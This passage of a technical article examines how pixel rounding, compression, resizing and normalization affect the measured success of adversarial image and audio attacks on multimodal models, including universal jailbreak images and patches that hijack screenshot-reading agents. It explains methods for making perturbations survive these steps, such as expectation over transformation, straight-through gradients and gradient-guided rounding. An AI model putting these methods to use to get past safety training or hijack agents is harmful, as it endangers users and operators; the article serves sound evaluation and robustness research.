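# How 8-bit saving, resizing and compression change the measured success of attacks on multimodal models

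## From an optimized perturbation to what the model receives

An adversarial attack on a multimodal model, which accepts images or audio as well as text, deliberately changes a picture or recording so that the model produces an output the attacker wants. The change, called a perturbation, is usually small, and a person comparing the original and altered pictures may see no difference. Such attacks began with image classifiers more than a decade ago. Attacks on chat models typically aim to get an answer that safety training would otherwise block.

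Researchers usually compute perturbations as floating-point numbers in memory, but a deployed model works from a file. Between the attacker's numbers and the model's first layer, software rounds, resizes, compresses and rescales the image. This sequence of steps, called the processing pipeline, can erase a perturbation, alter it or leave it unchanged, so the measured success of an attack depends partly on how much of the pipeline the experimenters ran.

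### How a model takes in an image or a sound

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a common design. A vision encoder divides the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the merger then combines the lists from each block of 2×2 neighbouring patches into one visual token, in the format the language model uses. The language model processes these visual tokens together with the tokens of the user's text and generates the answer.

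*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens as HW/(D²P²) for an image of H by W pixels, with patches of side P merged in D×D blocks. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, reports that an 896×896 image becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which has 14-pixel patches, and 784 in its successor Qwen3-VL, which has 16-pixel patches, so the two models divide the same image at different patch boundaries.

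Audio language models process a recording in one of two ways, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes the more familiar one. Software first resamples the recording, computing new sample values at a rate of 16,000 per second. It then converts the result into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. An encoder and an adapter then do the jobs that the vision encoder and merger do for images.

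The other route, in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), passes the sound through a neural codec, a learned audio compression algorithm that outputs 40 tokens per second from a fixed vocabulary of 4,096. That is 480 bits per second, compared with 384,000 for the same sound stored as ordinary 16-bit samples. A perturbation too weak to change any token does not change the language model's input.

### What the attacker optimizes, and what counts as success

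An attacker who holds a model's weights can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. They measured how far a model's answer was from an agreeable opening phrase, passed the gradient of that error back through the language model, the adapter and the vision encoder to the pixels, and adjusted the pixels. They repeated this over many questions until one image made the model begin with that phrase, whatever the user asked.

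The standard procedure for such adjustments is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here L is the error of a model with weights θ on the correct answer y. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the error. The operator Π then brings the image back into S, the set of permitted changes around the original x. To make the model produce a particular text, an attacker flips the sign of the step, which lowers the error on that text. Most often S limits the change in each colour value to at most ε. A common choice is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight levels, where a level is one step on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit pixel value. The formula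 does not require whole levels, and a perturbation optimized this way consists mostly of fractional numbers of levels.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts or inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal, as judged by a person or a program. Rahmatullaev and colleagues count the responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labels unsafe. When they scored one existing set of attacks on the model Phi-3.5 with two judges, the ASR was 3.8% with one and 16.1% with the other.

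The number of attempts also affects the measured attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for one text attack and 31% for another. The first was allowed 392 responses per prompt and the second only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The paper's literature review also found that papers frequently define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the accompanying code.

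### One image, step by step

When an attacker finishes optimizing a perturbation for a photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, the perturbed image is a tensor in memory, an array of 2.88 million floating-point numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The tensor-level result is the attack's success measured on these numbers.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number, so saving an image rounds every value. If an attacker raises a value from 120 to 120.4, rounding erases the change, while an increase to 120.6 is rounded up to 121, which makes the change two thirds larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reported attack success only after this rounding, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) recommended that everyone measure attack success rate on whole-number images.

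The rounded image is then saved to a file. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPEG discards fine detail to save space, so the reloaded pixels differ from those saved. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), one attack on Qwen-VL had an ASR of 92% on untouched images and 6% after JPEG compression at quality 90, a mild setting. The file-level result is the success measured on the saved and reloaded file.

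A website, a messaging app or the service in front of the model may then shrink the file or encode it again, and outsiders rarely know which. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) treats a deployed service's image handling as unknown, and distinguishes only between services that resize every image to one fixed size and those whose working resolution depends on the image. The deployed result is the attack's success when the image passes through the real service.

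Models differ most in how they resize and pad images. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, pads an image to a square and shrinks it to 336×336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Each resized pixel represents roughly 13 pixels of the photograph, and 8 of the 24 rows of patches contain only padding.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the InternVL and QwenVL families resize images, and by its account they would treat the same file quite differently. InternVL picks a grid of at most twelve tiles that matches the picture's proportions, here three by two, resizes the picture to fill it and cuts out tiles of 448×448. The photograph would be slightly enlarged, to 1,344×896. QwenVL resizes the whole picture to a target pixel count and would keep this one close to its original size. Resizing can differ even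 within one system. The system in *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) contains an object detector and a VLM, and each resizes the same image by its own rules.

The software then normalizes the pixel values. It divides by 255 if it has not already done so, subtracts a fixed average for each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For the red channel of the detector just mentioned, those constants are 0.485 and 0.229, so one level becomes a step of 0.017. Normalization loses no information, but it can lead to mistakes with units. A size limit of 0.031 is eight levels on the 0 to 1 scale, but fewer than two if the code applies it to the normalized red values.

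Finally, the model divides the processed image into patches. If an earlier step has shifted the image by a few pixels, the patch borders cut the attacker's pattern in different places than those it was optimized for.

Sound goes through a parallel series of steps:

| Step | Image | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized numbers | floating-point colour values | floating-point waveform samples |
| Rounding | 256 levels | usually 65,536 levels (16-bit) |
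| File format | PNG (exact) or JPEG (lossy) | WAV (normally exact) or MP3, Opus (lossy) |
| Upload | re-encoding by a site or service | re-encoding by a site, app or phone call |
| Fitting to the model | resizing, padding, tiling | averaging the channels, resampling, trimming |
| Normalization | fixed mean and standard deviation | sometimes scaling to a set peak or loudness |
| Division | patches, then visual tokens | spectrogram windows or codec tokens |

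Rounding alters sound less than images because the steps are 256 times finer. Averaging the channels has no close counterpart in the image column, and it can completely remove a perturbation, such as one added to the left channel and subtracted from the right.

### Optimizing with the steps included

A pipeline-unaware attack optimizes the tensor as if the model would receive it unchanged. A pipeline-aware attack includes the processing in the optimization loop. Two techniques make this possible.

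Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with steps the attacker cannot predict exactly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it because ordinary adversarial images often stopped working after a slight rotation or a change of light. In place of the model's response to one image, the attacker optimizes the average response over a distribution T of transformations t:

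$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

The function d measures how different the altered image x′ and the original x look after the same transformation. At every step the attacker draws a fresh sample of transformations and follows the average gradient. In 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, an image classifier labelled a turtle 3D-printed with this method as a rifle. A wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a comparison between an EoT attack and an ordinary one should hold the size limit fixed.

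Rounding poses a different problem. Its output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and tells the attacker nothing. The straight-through estimator gets around this by running the real step forwards and pretending, when computing gradients, that the step did nothing. Bengio and colleagues named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. For a model f behind a processing step g whose output stays close to its input, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write it as

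$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose the stored value is 120.4, so the model receives 120. The attacker computes the gradient at 120 but applies the update to 120.4. After a few such updates, the stored value passes 120.5 and the model receives 121. For steps that change the input more heavily, the attacker stops assuming the step did nothing and uses a smooth approximation of it, again only when computing gradients. The 2018 paper used these methods, along with EoT, against nine published defenses. Seven had appeared strong because they broke the attacker's gradients, and six of those seven failed completely against these methods.

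*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. The attack accounts for the image pipeline by rounding the perturbation to whole levels after each PGD step and replacing the agent's resizing with a differentiable approximation. Because this approximation differs from the real resizing, the final test has to run the real one.

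### Hidden variables

A processing step is a hidden variable only when it affects the result, differs between the experiments being compared, and goes unreported. Readers can allow for a reported difference, and a step that is identical in both experiments cannot explain a gap between their results. An identical step still limits what readers can conclude from either result about a deployed system.

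Testing one attack on raw tensors and another on saved images can reverse their ranking. Suppose one team passes attack A's tensor directly to a VLM and succeeds on 80 of 100 prompts. Another team tests attack B on the same model and prompts, but saves each image as PNG and reopens it first, and succeeds on 60. A survey then ranks A above B. But most of A's perturbation is smaller than half an 8-bit level, so rounding removes it, and A would have succeeded on only 30 prompts if the first team had saved its images. B changes pixels by whole levels and succeeds on 60 either way, so it is the stronger attack for anyone sending files.

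Suppose an auditor sends B's files to two models. Model X shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, and B succeeds on 10 prompts. Model Y keeps the full resolution, and B succeeds on 55. If an attacker who includes the shrinking in the optimization also reaches 55 on X, then X's apparent safety advantage came from the resizing and from an attack that ignored it, not from X's training.

Small differences in resizing can change a model's answer even without an attack. In one example from *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026), changing an image's height by one pixel switched MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four tiles to two and turned a right answer into a wrong one. One-pixel resizes changed whether the answer was correct more often when they also switched the tiling or token layout, by an average of 5.6 percentage points across seven models.

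*One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) documents how several audio models process their input. One averages the channels and resamples with a particular filter, another converts everything to 16-bit mono WAV, and the processing for Qwen3-Omni depends on the installed version of a software package. A routine update to that package could change what Qwen3-Omni receives, even though the model's name stays the same.

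### Why an attack fails

A low ASR invites the conclusion that the model is robust. Two other explanations come first.

When an attack has no effect, preprocessing may have erased the perturbation. The model receives only the output of the last preprocessing step, and once two images become identical at some step in a single chain, no later step can tell them apart. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certified Interface Aliases* with pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but become bit-identical arrays after resizing. The model's decision scores were the same for both images in all 18 pairs they scored. They point out that, from the outside, a model that never received a piece of evidence behaves just like one that received it and did not use it. Experimenters who can run the preprocessing code can check for this by comparing the processed arrays with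 and without the perturbation.

An attack can also fail because the perturbation arrives intact but does not transfer, meaning it exploits features of the model it was built on that another model lacks. Aichberger and colleagues optimized one image patch against three models of the Llama 3.2 family, and it hijacked agents built on any of them in at least nine of ten attempts. It failed on a fourth model of the family that they had left out of the optimization, but the probability of the malicious output rose slightly, which suggests the perturbation was reaching the model. Transfer can also fail between inputs. Patches optimized for one user prompt and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but their ASR ranged from 31% to 100% with other prompts on the same screenshot and was zero on other screenshots.

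It makes sense to say that a model resisted only if an attack built for that model and optimized through its real pipeline still fails. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the attack that was tried. In the experiments by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, Phi-3.5 had the lowest ASR of four models (20.5%) when the image was trained towards one fixed opening phrase, but the highest (93.4%) when it was trained towards a varied set of phrases. The four models also preprocess images differently, so neither ranking isolates the effect of safety training.

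## Rounding to 8-bit pixel values

Rounding deletes any change to a colour value that is smaller than half a level, as when 120.4 goes back to 120, and this can remove an attack completely. It adds a nearly random error to larger changes, but this error should usually make almost no difference to the attack's success.

### Deletion and random error

The original image consists of whole numbers. Call one of its values x and the attacker's change to it u. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, point out that rounding, written R, then acts on the change alone:

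$$R(x+u) = x + R(u)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes just one of the fixed-size steps that projected gradient descent repeats. Rounding removes FGSM's changes completely when the step size ε is below half a pixel level. When ε is between half a level and one level, rounding strengthens the attack, because every change becomes a full level.

Most attacks change different pixel values by different amounts. Bonnet and colleagues modelled such a perturbation of a 299×299 colour image as a random direction with a fixed total size. In this model, rounding shrinks the perturbation when the mean squared change is below 0.08, or a typical change of about 0.28 levels. At that size, rounding returns roughly 92% of the values to their originals, and the other 8% end up a full level away. If the typical change is 0.1 levels, the saved file will usually be identical to the original photograph.

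Changes of several levels behave differently. Rounding turns a change of 3.7 levels into 4, an error of 0.3. Over many values the fractional parts spread out, so the error q acts like a random number drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Its average is zero and its variance is

$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} q^2\,dq = \frac{1}{12}$$

The rounding error therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29 levels. It does not depend on the attack, so the error matters less as the perturbation grows.

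### How much the random error should matter

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, treats a model's response to a small change as linear: each input value has a weight, and the response is the sum of weights times changes. If n weights have average magnitude m and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the response grows by εmn. These small changes add up because they all push the response the same way, whereas rounding errors push it in random directions and mostly cancel.

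Take a 336×336 colour image, which has 338,688 values, and suppose that the gradient has the same magnitude m at each of them. An attacker who moves every value 8 levels in the helpful direction gains 8mn. The rounding errors contribute a random sum with mean zero and standard deviation m√(n/12). Their size relative to the gain is

$$\frac{m\sqrt{n/12}}{8mn} = \frac{1}{8\sqrt{12n}} = \frac{1}{16{,}128} \approx 6.2\times10^{-5}$$

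or about 6 parts in 100,000.

Real attacks are less efficient than this ideal. If only 1% of the values carried all of the gradient, the ratio would be ten times larger. If the perturbation were also so badly aligned that it achieved only a hundredth of the possible gain, the ratio would grow another hundredfold, to about 6%. As long as the linear approximation holds, random rounding error would seriously weaken an 8-level attack only under fairly extreme assumptions.

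The experiments that come closest to testing this on vision-language models had similar results. In *Seeing No Evil*, Gaussian noise several times stronger than rounding error left the ASR on Qwen-VL relatively high. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) describes an attack that makes a VLM write needlessly long answers, and tests it on Flamingo with a quantization defense, which reduces the precision of pixel values. Neither the length of the answers nor their accuracy changed significantly. However, many different unsafe answers count as a success for the first attack, and many different long answers for the second, so a slight change in the output doesn't lower the score.

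### Why saving breaks some attacks anyway

Many attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, and rounding is most likely to erase perturbations of this kind. The best-known example is C&W, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its most common version minimizes the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image, plus a penalty that stays positive until the model gives the wrong answer.

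The effect of rounding depends heavily on image size. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 is a typical change of 4.6 levels per value in a 28×28 greyscale image. In a 299×299 colour photograph, the same distance is only 0.25 levels per value, and rounding would delete most of it. Experimenters who test saving only on small images can therefore easily miss how much it weakens attacks on larger ones.

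Carlini and Wagner ignored the whole-number requirement during optimization, then rounded each pixel value to the nearest level, noting that this "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example." When they needed to restore an attack after rounding, they searched nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time, which always worked. They also noted that rounding rarely affected FGSM at 10% of the pixel range, but that they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller changes. Small perturbations can survive saving if they consist of whole levels. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

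Curvature is another reason for failure. When an optimizer has nearly finished and the size limit is not holding it back, the gradient at the final image is close to zero. The linear estimate then has little to work with, and the next term in the expansion takes over. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss L, the average effect of rounding errors q is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+q)] - L(x) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{H_{ii}}{12} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{24}$$

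The loss curves upwards at a minimum, so the second-order effects of the rounding errors add up, whereas the linear ones would have cancelled. The total increase in loss is small if the minimum is wide and flat, but in a narrow minimum it can be enough to make the attack fail, even when the perturbation spans many pixel levels and rounding removes almost none of it.

The damage from a given rise in loss depends on the margin by which the attack succeeded. In Carlini and Wagner's attacks, a parameter κ sets how far ahead of the other classes the target class must be. They set κ to zero for their main attacks, so the optimizer produces an image just past the point where the model changes its answer.

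An attack that aims for an exact sentence can fail at any token when the image is rounded. If the model always picks its most probable token, every target token must rank first when its turn comes. If each token had a 99% chance of staying first after rounding, independently of the others, a 50-token sentence would survive 61% of the time, compared with 99% for a single class label. At 95% per token, the sentence would survive 8% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the tokens of a real sentence are not independent, but they show why a result for image classifiers may be too optimistic for an attack that has to produce a particular web address or command.

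### Which optimization methods produce fractions

Whether a tensor holds fractional levels depends on how the attacker updates it. Sign-gradient steps can avoid fractions. The original image has whole values and the sign of a gradient is −1, 0 or 1, so a step of exactly one level adds a whole number to each value. If the size limit is also whole, such as 8 levels, clipping a value to that limit or to the range from 0 to 255 gives a whole number too. The values therefore stay whole after any number of steps, and the tensor already equals the file apart from tiny floating-point errors, which rounding removes.

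The step size and the limit both have to be whole numbers of pixel levels to avoid fractional pixel values. Dividing a limit of 8 levels into ten equal steps gives steps of 0.8 levels. The common limit of 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 7.9 levels, so clipping to it also leaves fractions. Rounding then increases every change at the limit to 8 levels, slightly over the limit.

Projected gradient descent often starts from a random point inside the permitted range, which also leaves pixel values between whole levels. If a value starts 0.37 above a whole level, steps of one level preserve that offset until the value reaches the limit of the range. Drawing the random start from whole levels would solve the problem.

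Adam, a general-purpose optimizer, scales the step for each value using its recent gradients, so it produces fractions within the first few updates. C&W uses Adam to optimize an unrestricted number w and sets the pixel value to ½(tanh(w) + 1). This keeps the pixel value between 0 and 1 but allows any fraction in between.

Optimizing the tensor after normalization also produces fractional pixel values. With the red-channel standard deviation of 0.229 mentioned earlier, a step of 0.01 in normalized units is 0.58 levels. Other channels usually have different constants, so one step size cannot be a whole level in all of them. An attacker who optimizes the tensor after resizing has a further problem, because its values are not the pixels of the file. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so the model's own software can pass it fractional values, but the attacker still has to find a whole-number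 image that resizes to them.

### Measured losses on image classifiers

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, a 2019 study from Nanjing and ShanghaiTech universities, analysed 35 published methods for generating adversarial images and found that 34 searched among continuous values. Five of the 34 took rounding into account in some way, leaving 29 exposed to rounding errors. The researchers had also come across many questions on GitHub from users asking why their adversarial examples stopped working once saved.

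They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings and compared success in memory with success after conversion to whole levels. Fourteen tools had fewer successes after conversion, and eight of those lost more than half. The table gives some of the results on 100 ImageNet photographs. Every tool in the table succeeded on all images in memory, so the last column is also the survival rate, the share of initially successful attacks that still succeed after a processing step.

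| Attack | How it sets the changes | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | repeated sign steps of whole levels | 100% |
| GenAttack | evolutionary search | 91% |
| L-BFGS | general-purpose optimizer | 77% |
| NES-PGD | estimated gradients, varying step size | 53% |
| DeepFool | short steps to the nearest class boundary | 23% |
| C&W (Euclidean) | Adam with tanh, smallest distance | 10% |

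The researchers warn against comparing the tools with one another because they attacked different classifiers, but comparisons within each row are sound. The results fit the arithmetic of rounding: the method that changes pixels in whole levels lost nothing, and the two that search for the smallest change that causes an error lost the most.

One of the team's side experiments kept the attack the same but varied whether a binary search followed it. Foolbox, a widely used software library, runs this search by default between the original image and the attacked one, to find the point closest to the original that still fools the model. With the search on, the share of BIM's successes lost to rounding rose from none to 90%. The search had replaced whole-level pixel changes with smaller, fractional ones and used up the margin by which the attack fooled the model. Two papers' BIM results could differ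 by this much because of a default setting.

Changing settings rarely helped. Lowering FGSM's limit from 0.3, or 76.5 levels, to 76 levels removed its loss of 0.03%. Three other tools, including C&W with a higher confidence parameter, improved but needed larger perturbations or more queries to the model. In a test on digit images, C&W with the pixel-by-pixel repair also did much better, without larger perturbations. C&W's poor score in the table therefore reflects how people commonly ran it, without the repair its inventors had described.

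Researchers disagreed about how many papers had accounted for rounding. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, wrote that many had, though some did not mention it explicitly. In their own experiments, they undid the model's preprocessing, then clipped and rounded the image before testing it on other classifiers. Bonnet and colleagues found that 88% of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences in 2019 proposed attacks whose outputs had continuous values and so were not ordinary images. They added, with some amusement, that checking for whole-number inputs would be the simplest defense and would block most attacks.

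An attacker can round each value to the whole level just above or just below it, instead of always choosing the nearest. Bonnet and colleagues used the model's gradient to choose a combination of these roundings that kept the attack working. Similarly, *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rounds a value up if the gradient indicates that a higher value would help the attack, and down otherwise. If the attack still fails, the method ranks the pixels by their influence on the output and shifts the most influential fifth by one level in each direction.

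On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three classifiers, Zhu and colleagues found that the C&W attack succeeded on 25% to 34% of images after ordinary rounding and on 95% to 98% with their method. Projected gradient descent already succeeded on 95% to 97% after ordinary rounding, which left little room for improvement. When images were built on one classifier and tested on another, the method raised success by only about one percentage point on average.

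One of their results supports the view that C&W fails because rounding deletes its small changes. On the classifier Inception-v3, C&W had a success rate of 82% when the fractional part of each pixel value was cut off, but 25% when values were rounded to the nearest level. Truncation turns 119.9 into 119, so every slight decrease the attacker wanted becomes a decrease of a whole level, while the increases disappear. Rounding by gradient direction also enlarges the perturbation, by up to one level per value. Part of the gain from such methods therefore comes from a larger change to the image, so a fair comparison has to measure the perturbation in the saved file.

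### Saving images that attack vision-language models

There is less published evidence on vision-language models. Rahmatullaev and colleagues trained a single image to make a model agree to almost any request. In their first experiments, with one model and one prompt, the generated text was very sensitive to small changes in the optimized image, and saving the image with 8-bit values and reloading it could disrupt the attack.

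Rounding small changes to zero is an unlikely explanation. Their method uses an optimizer related to Adam and a tanh function that caps the change at a value between 0.1 and 0.5, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be about 13 to 64 levels. Individual changes may have been much smaller than the cap, but with that much room, most were probably not under half a level. Narrow minima and exact target phrases fit the description better.

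To counter this, they added normally distributed random noise to the image at every optimization step, and kept adjusting the noise's standard deviation to match that of the difference between the optimized tensor and its saved copy. If the fractions are evenly spread, this standard deviation is about 0.29 levels. The optimizer then minimizes the average loss over randomly perturbed copies of the image. By the formula for curvature above, this average is higher around a narrow minimum than around a flat one of equal depth, so the noise steers the attack towards images that rounding affects less. This is a simple case of expectation over transformation, with the noise as the transformation.

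Noise does not protect against deletion, because the noisy copies still contain the attacker's sub-level changes on average, while the saved file contains none of them. Rounding the image inside the optimization loop, as Aichberger and colleagues did for their screenshot patches, exposes the optimizer to both effects.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues do not report attack success rates before and after saving, and they did not run the attack without the noise for comparison. They also do not specify whether their published rates come from tensors or from reloaded files. They show that saving can break this kind of attack, but they do not estimate how often it does so or how much the noise helps.

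Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, adopted the same noise so that their attack images would survive saving as PNG. They too optimized with Adam and a tanh function, for 2,000 steps, against between two and four open models at once. The noise was part of their standard settings, so its contribution cannot be separated out from their results. They then passed the optimized image through a ready-made neural network that converts it into a perturbation of at most 16 levels, added that perturbation to an ordinary photograph or screenshot, and showed the result to the models they tested. They had optimized the first image to withstand rounding, but not the final perturbation.

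Liu and Lao's scoring shows how much stricter it is to require the attacker's exact phrase than to count any changed answer. A text-similarity measure counted the answer as changed in 66.4% of 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and attacked images. The attacker's phrase appeared word for word, or nearly so, in only two pairs. Some answers contained a related phrase instead, such as "account number" where the target was "card number". Liu and Lao attribute most of the loss of exact wording to the second-stage network, which preserves a target's general theme better than its wording. They did not test rounding as a separate cause.

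## Resizing to the model's input resolution

Saving an image as 8-bit values changes each colour value by at most half a level. Resizing can change a perturbation much more because it combines several source pixels into one. Its effect can also differ greatly between two perturbations of equal strength, because fine detail mostly cancels out while smooth changes remain almost intact.

### Resizing as a linear map

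Each pixel of a resized image is a weighted sum of nearby pixels in the source image. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, divides the calculation into four steps. The software locates the centre of the output pixel on the source image, collects the source pixels around that point, gives each one a weight that depends on its distance, and adds up the weighted values. For one row of pixels I and a scale s (output size divided by input size), the result is

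$$I_s[n] = \sum_m I[m]\,K_s(G[n]-m), \qquad G[n] = \frac{n}{s}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)$$

Here G[n] is the centre of output pixel n in source coordinates, and K_s is the kernel, or weighting function. At half size, G[n] = 2n + ½, so each output pixel is centred midway between two source pixels. The software applies the same rule to the columns.

The weights depend on positions and not on colours, which makes resizing linear until the final rounding. With K for the complete table of weights, x for the image and δ for the perturbation,

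$$K(x+\delta) = Kx + K\delta$$

An evaluator can therefore work out what happens to a perturbation by resizing it alone. The simplest kernel, the box filter, takes a plain average. At half size it averages each pair of neighbours, so two patterns that both change every pixel by 8 levels have opposite fates:

$$(+8,-8,+8,-8)\to(0,0), \qquad (+8,+8,-8,-8)\to(+8,-8)$$

A size limit on the perturbation does not distinguish between these patterns. Position also matters, because moving the second pattern by one pixel turns it into +8, −8, −8, +8, which averages to zero as well.

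Most perturbations lie between these extremes. If every pixel moves up or down by 8 levels at random, the average of n pixels typically changes by about 8/√n levels. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the 1,200×800 photograph from the first section so that each output value covers about 13 source values, which reduces a random 8-level pattern to about 2.2 levels. A uniform 8-level change over a large area stays at 8 levels.

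Resizing reduces the photograph from 2.88 million colour values to about 226,000. With a linear resize, changes to the photograph along at least 92% of its independent directions have no effect on the smaller image. An attacker who optimizes the photograph without including the resize has no reason to avoid those directions.

Saving at 8 bits removes changes smaller than half a level, but some of these changes survive the rounding after a resize because the clean resized values are usually fractions. If a clean resized value is 100.4, a change of 0.2 that remains after resizing raises it to 100.6, which rounds to 101 instead of 100. If the clean value is 100.1, the same change has no effect. If the fractions are evenly spread, a change of 0.2 levels moves about one value in five by a full level, so the average change is still about 0.2 levels.

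Cakiroglu and colleagues searched for whole-number patterns that a resize erases completely. They proved that such patterns exist for every shrinking resize with fixed-point weights, but many require values too large for an 8-bit image. At half size, a box filter erases the pattern 1, −1, and the usual bilinear and bicubic filters erase 1, −3, 3, −1. A Lanczos filter at half size would require values of at least 63,150 levels. Shrinking by a factor of 1.5 would require values in the billions with a bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos filter.

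Exact erasure is therefore rare in ordinary use. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 200 benchmark images, and the model's software would not shrink any of them by a whole-number factor. Near-erasure is much easier to produce. They also computed 72 patterns that should vanish in real-number arithmetic, at factors from 1.41 to 8, and rounded them to whole levels. About 99% of the resized values were identical with and without the pattern. Because the other 1% differed, the model's inputs could not be proven identical, but an attack that depended on such a pattern would have lost nearly all of its signal.

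### Kernels and antialiasing

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single source pixel for each output pixel. Bilinear resizing uses a triangular kernel, whose weights fall linearly with distance. The bicubic kernel is a smooth curve that dips below zero further out, and the Lanczos kernel oscillates around zero. Both keep more detail than the bilinear kernel because their negative weights partly undo the blurring.

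When an image shrinks, the resizing kernel should widen in proportion so that each output pixel draws on all the source pixels it replaces, which is called antialiasing. Without it, fine detail turns into false coarse detail, an error called aliasing. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of shrinking a 100×100 image to 5×5. Each output pixel replaces 400 source pixels, but bilinear resizing without antialiasing uses only four of them. An attacker who controls the four pixels used for each output pixel can make a different picture appear when the image shrinks.

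The table shows how each kernel changes two repeating patterns when they are resized to half size. Values are in levels, before rounding. All kernels except nearest-neighbour include antialiasing, and the Lanczos kernel is the three-lobe version.

| Kernel | Source pixels used per row | +8, −8, +8, −8 … becomes | +8, +8, −8, −8 … becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | +8, +8 | +8, −8 |
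| Box | 2 | 0, 0 | +8, −8 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 0, 0 | +4, −4 |
| Bicubic | 8 | 0, 0 | +5.5, −5.5 |
| Lanczos | 12 | 0, 0 | +5.7, −5.7 |

Nearest-neighbour resizing aliases the alternating pattern into a uniform brightening. The triangular bilinear kernel halves the amplitude of a pattern that the box filter preserves, because it is wider than the box and includes some pixels of the opposite sign.

Two libraries' "bilinear" resizing can produce different pixels because only one library widens the kernel when shrinking an image. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python imaging library Pillow widened it automatically, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not with their default settings. This can make a large difference to an attacker. When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width, a widened bilinear kernel turns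 the repeating pattern −8, +8, +8, −8 into zero. A fixed-width kernel uses only the middle two pixels of each four and returns +8.

Torchvision, the image package that accompanies PyTorch, can resize with or without antialiasing. In tests by Cakiroglu and colleagues, torchvision with antialiasing on erased the same 1, −3, 3, −1 pattern that Pillow did, in both 8-bit and floating-point arithmetic. Reproducing a result therefore requires the antialiasing setting as well as the kernel's name.

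Libraries also differ in smaller ways, such as whether they compute with whole numbers or floating-point numbers, and when they round. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, reports that OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce different colour values from the same image file before any resizing. Accuracy dropped when the decoding software used at deployment differed from that used in training.

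Parmar and colleagues measured the combined effect on face photographs shrunk from 1,024 to 299 pixels. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features that a neural network extracts from them, with Pillow's bicubic output as the reference. Every set contained the same photographs, so the distance should have been close to zero.

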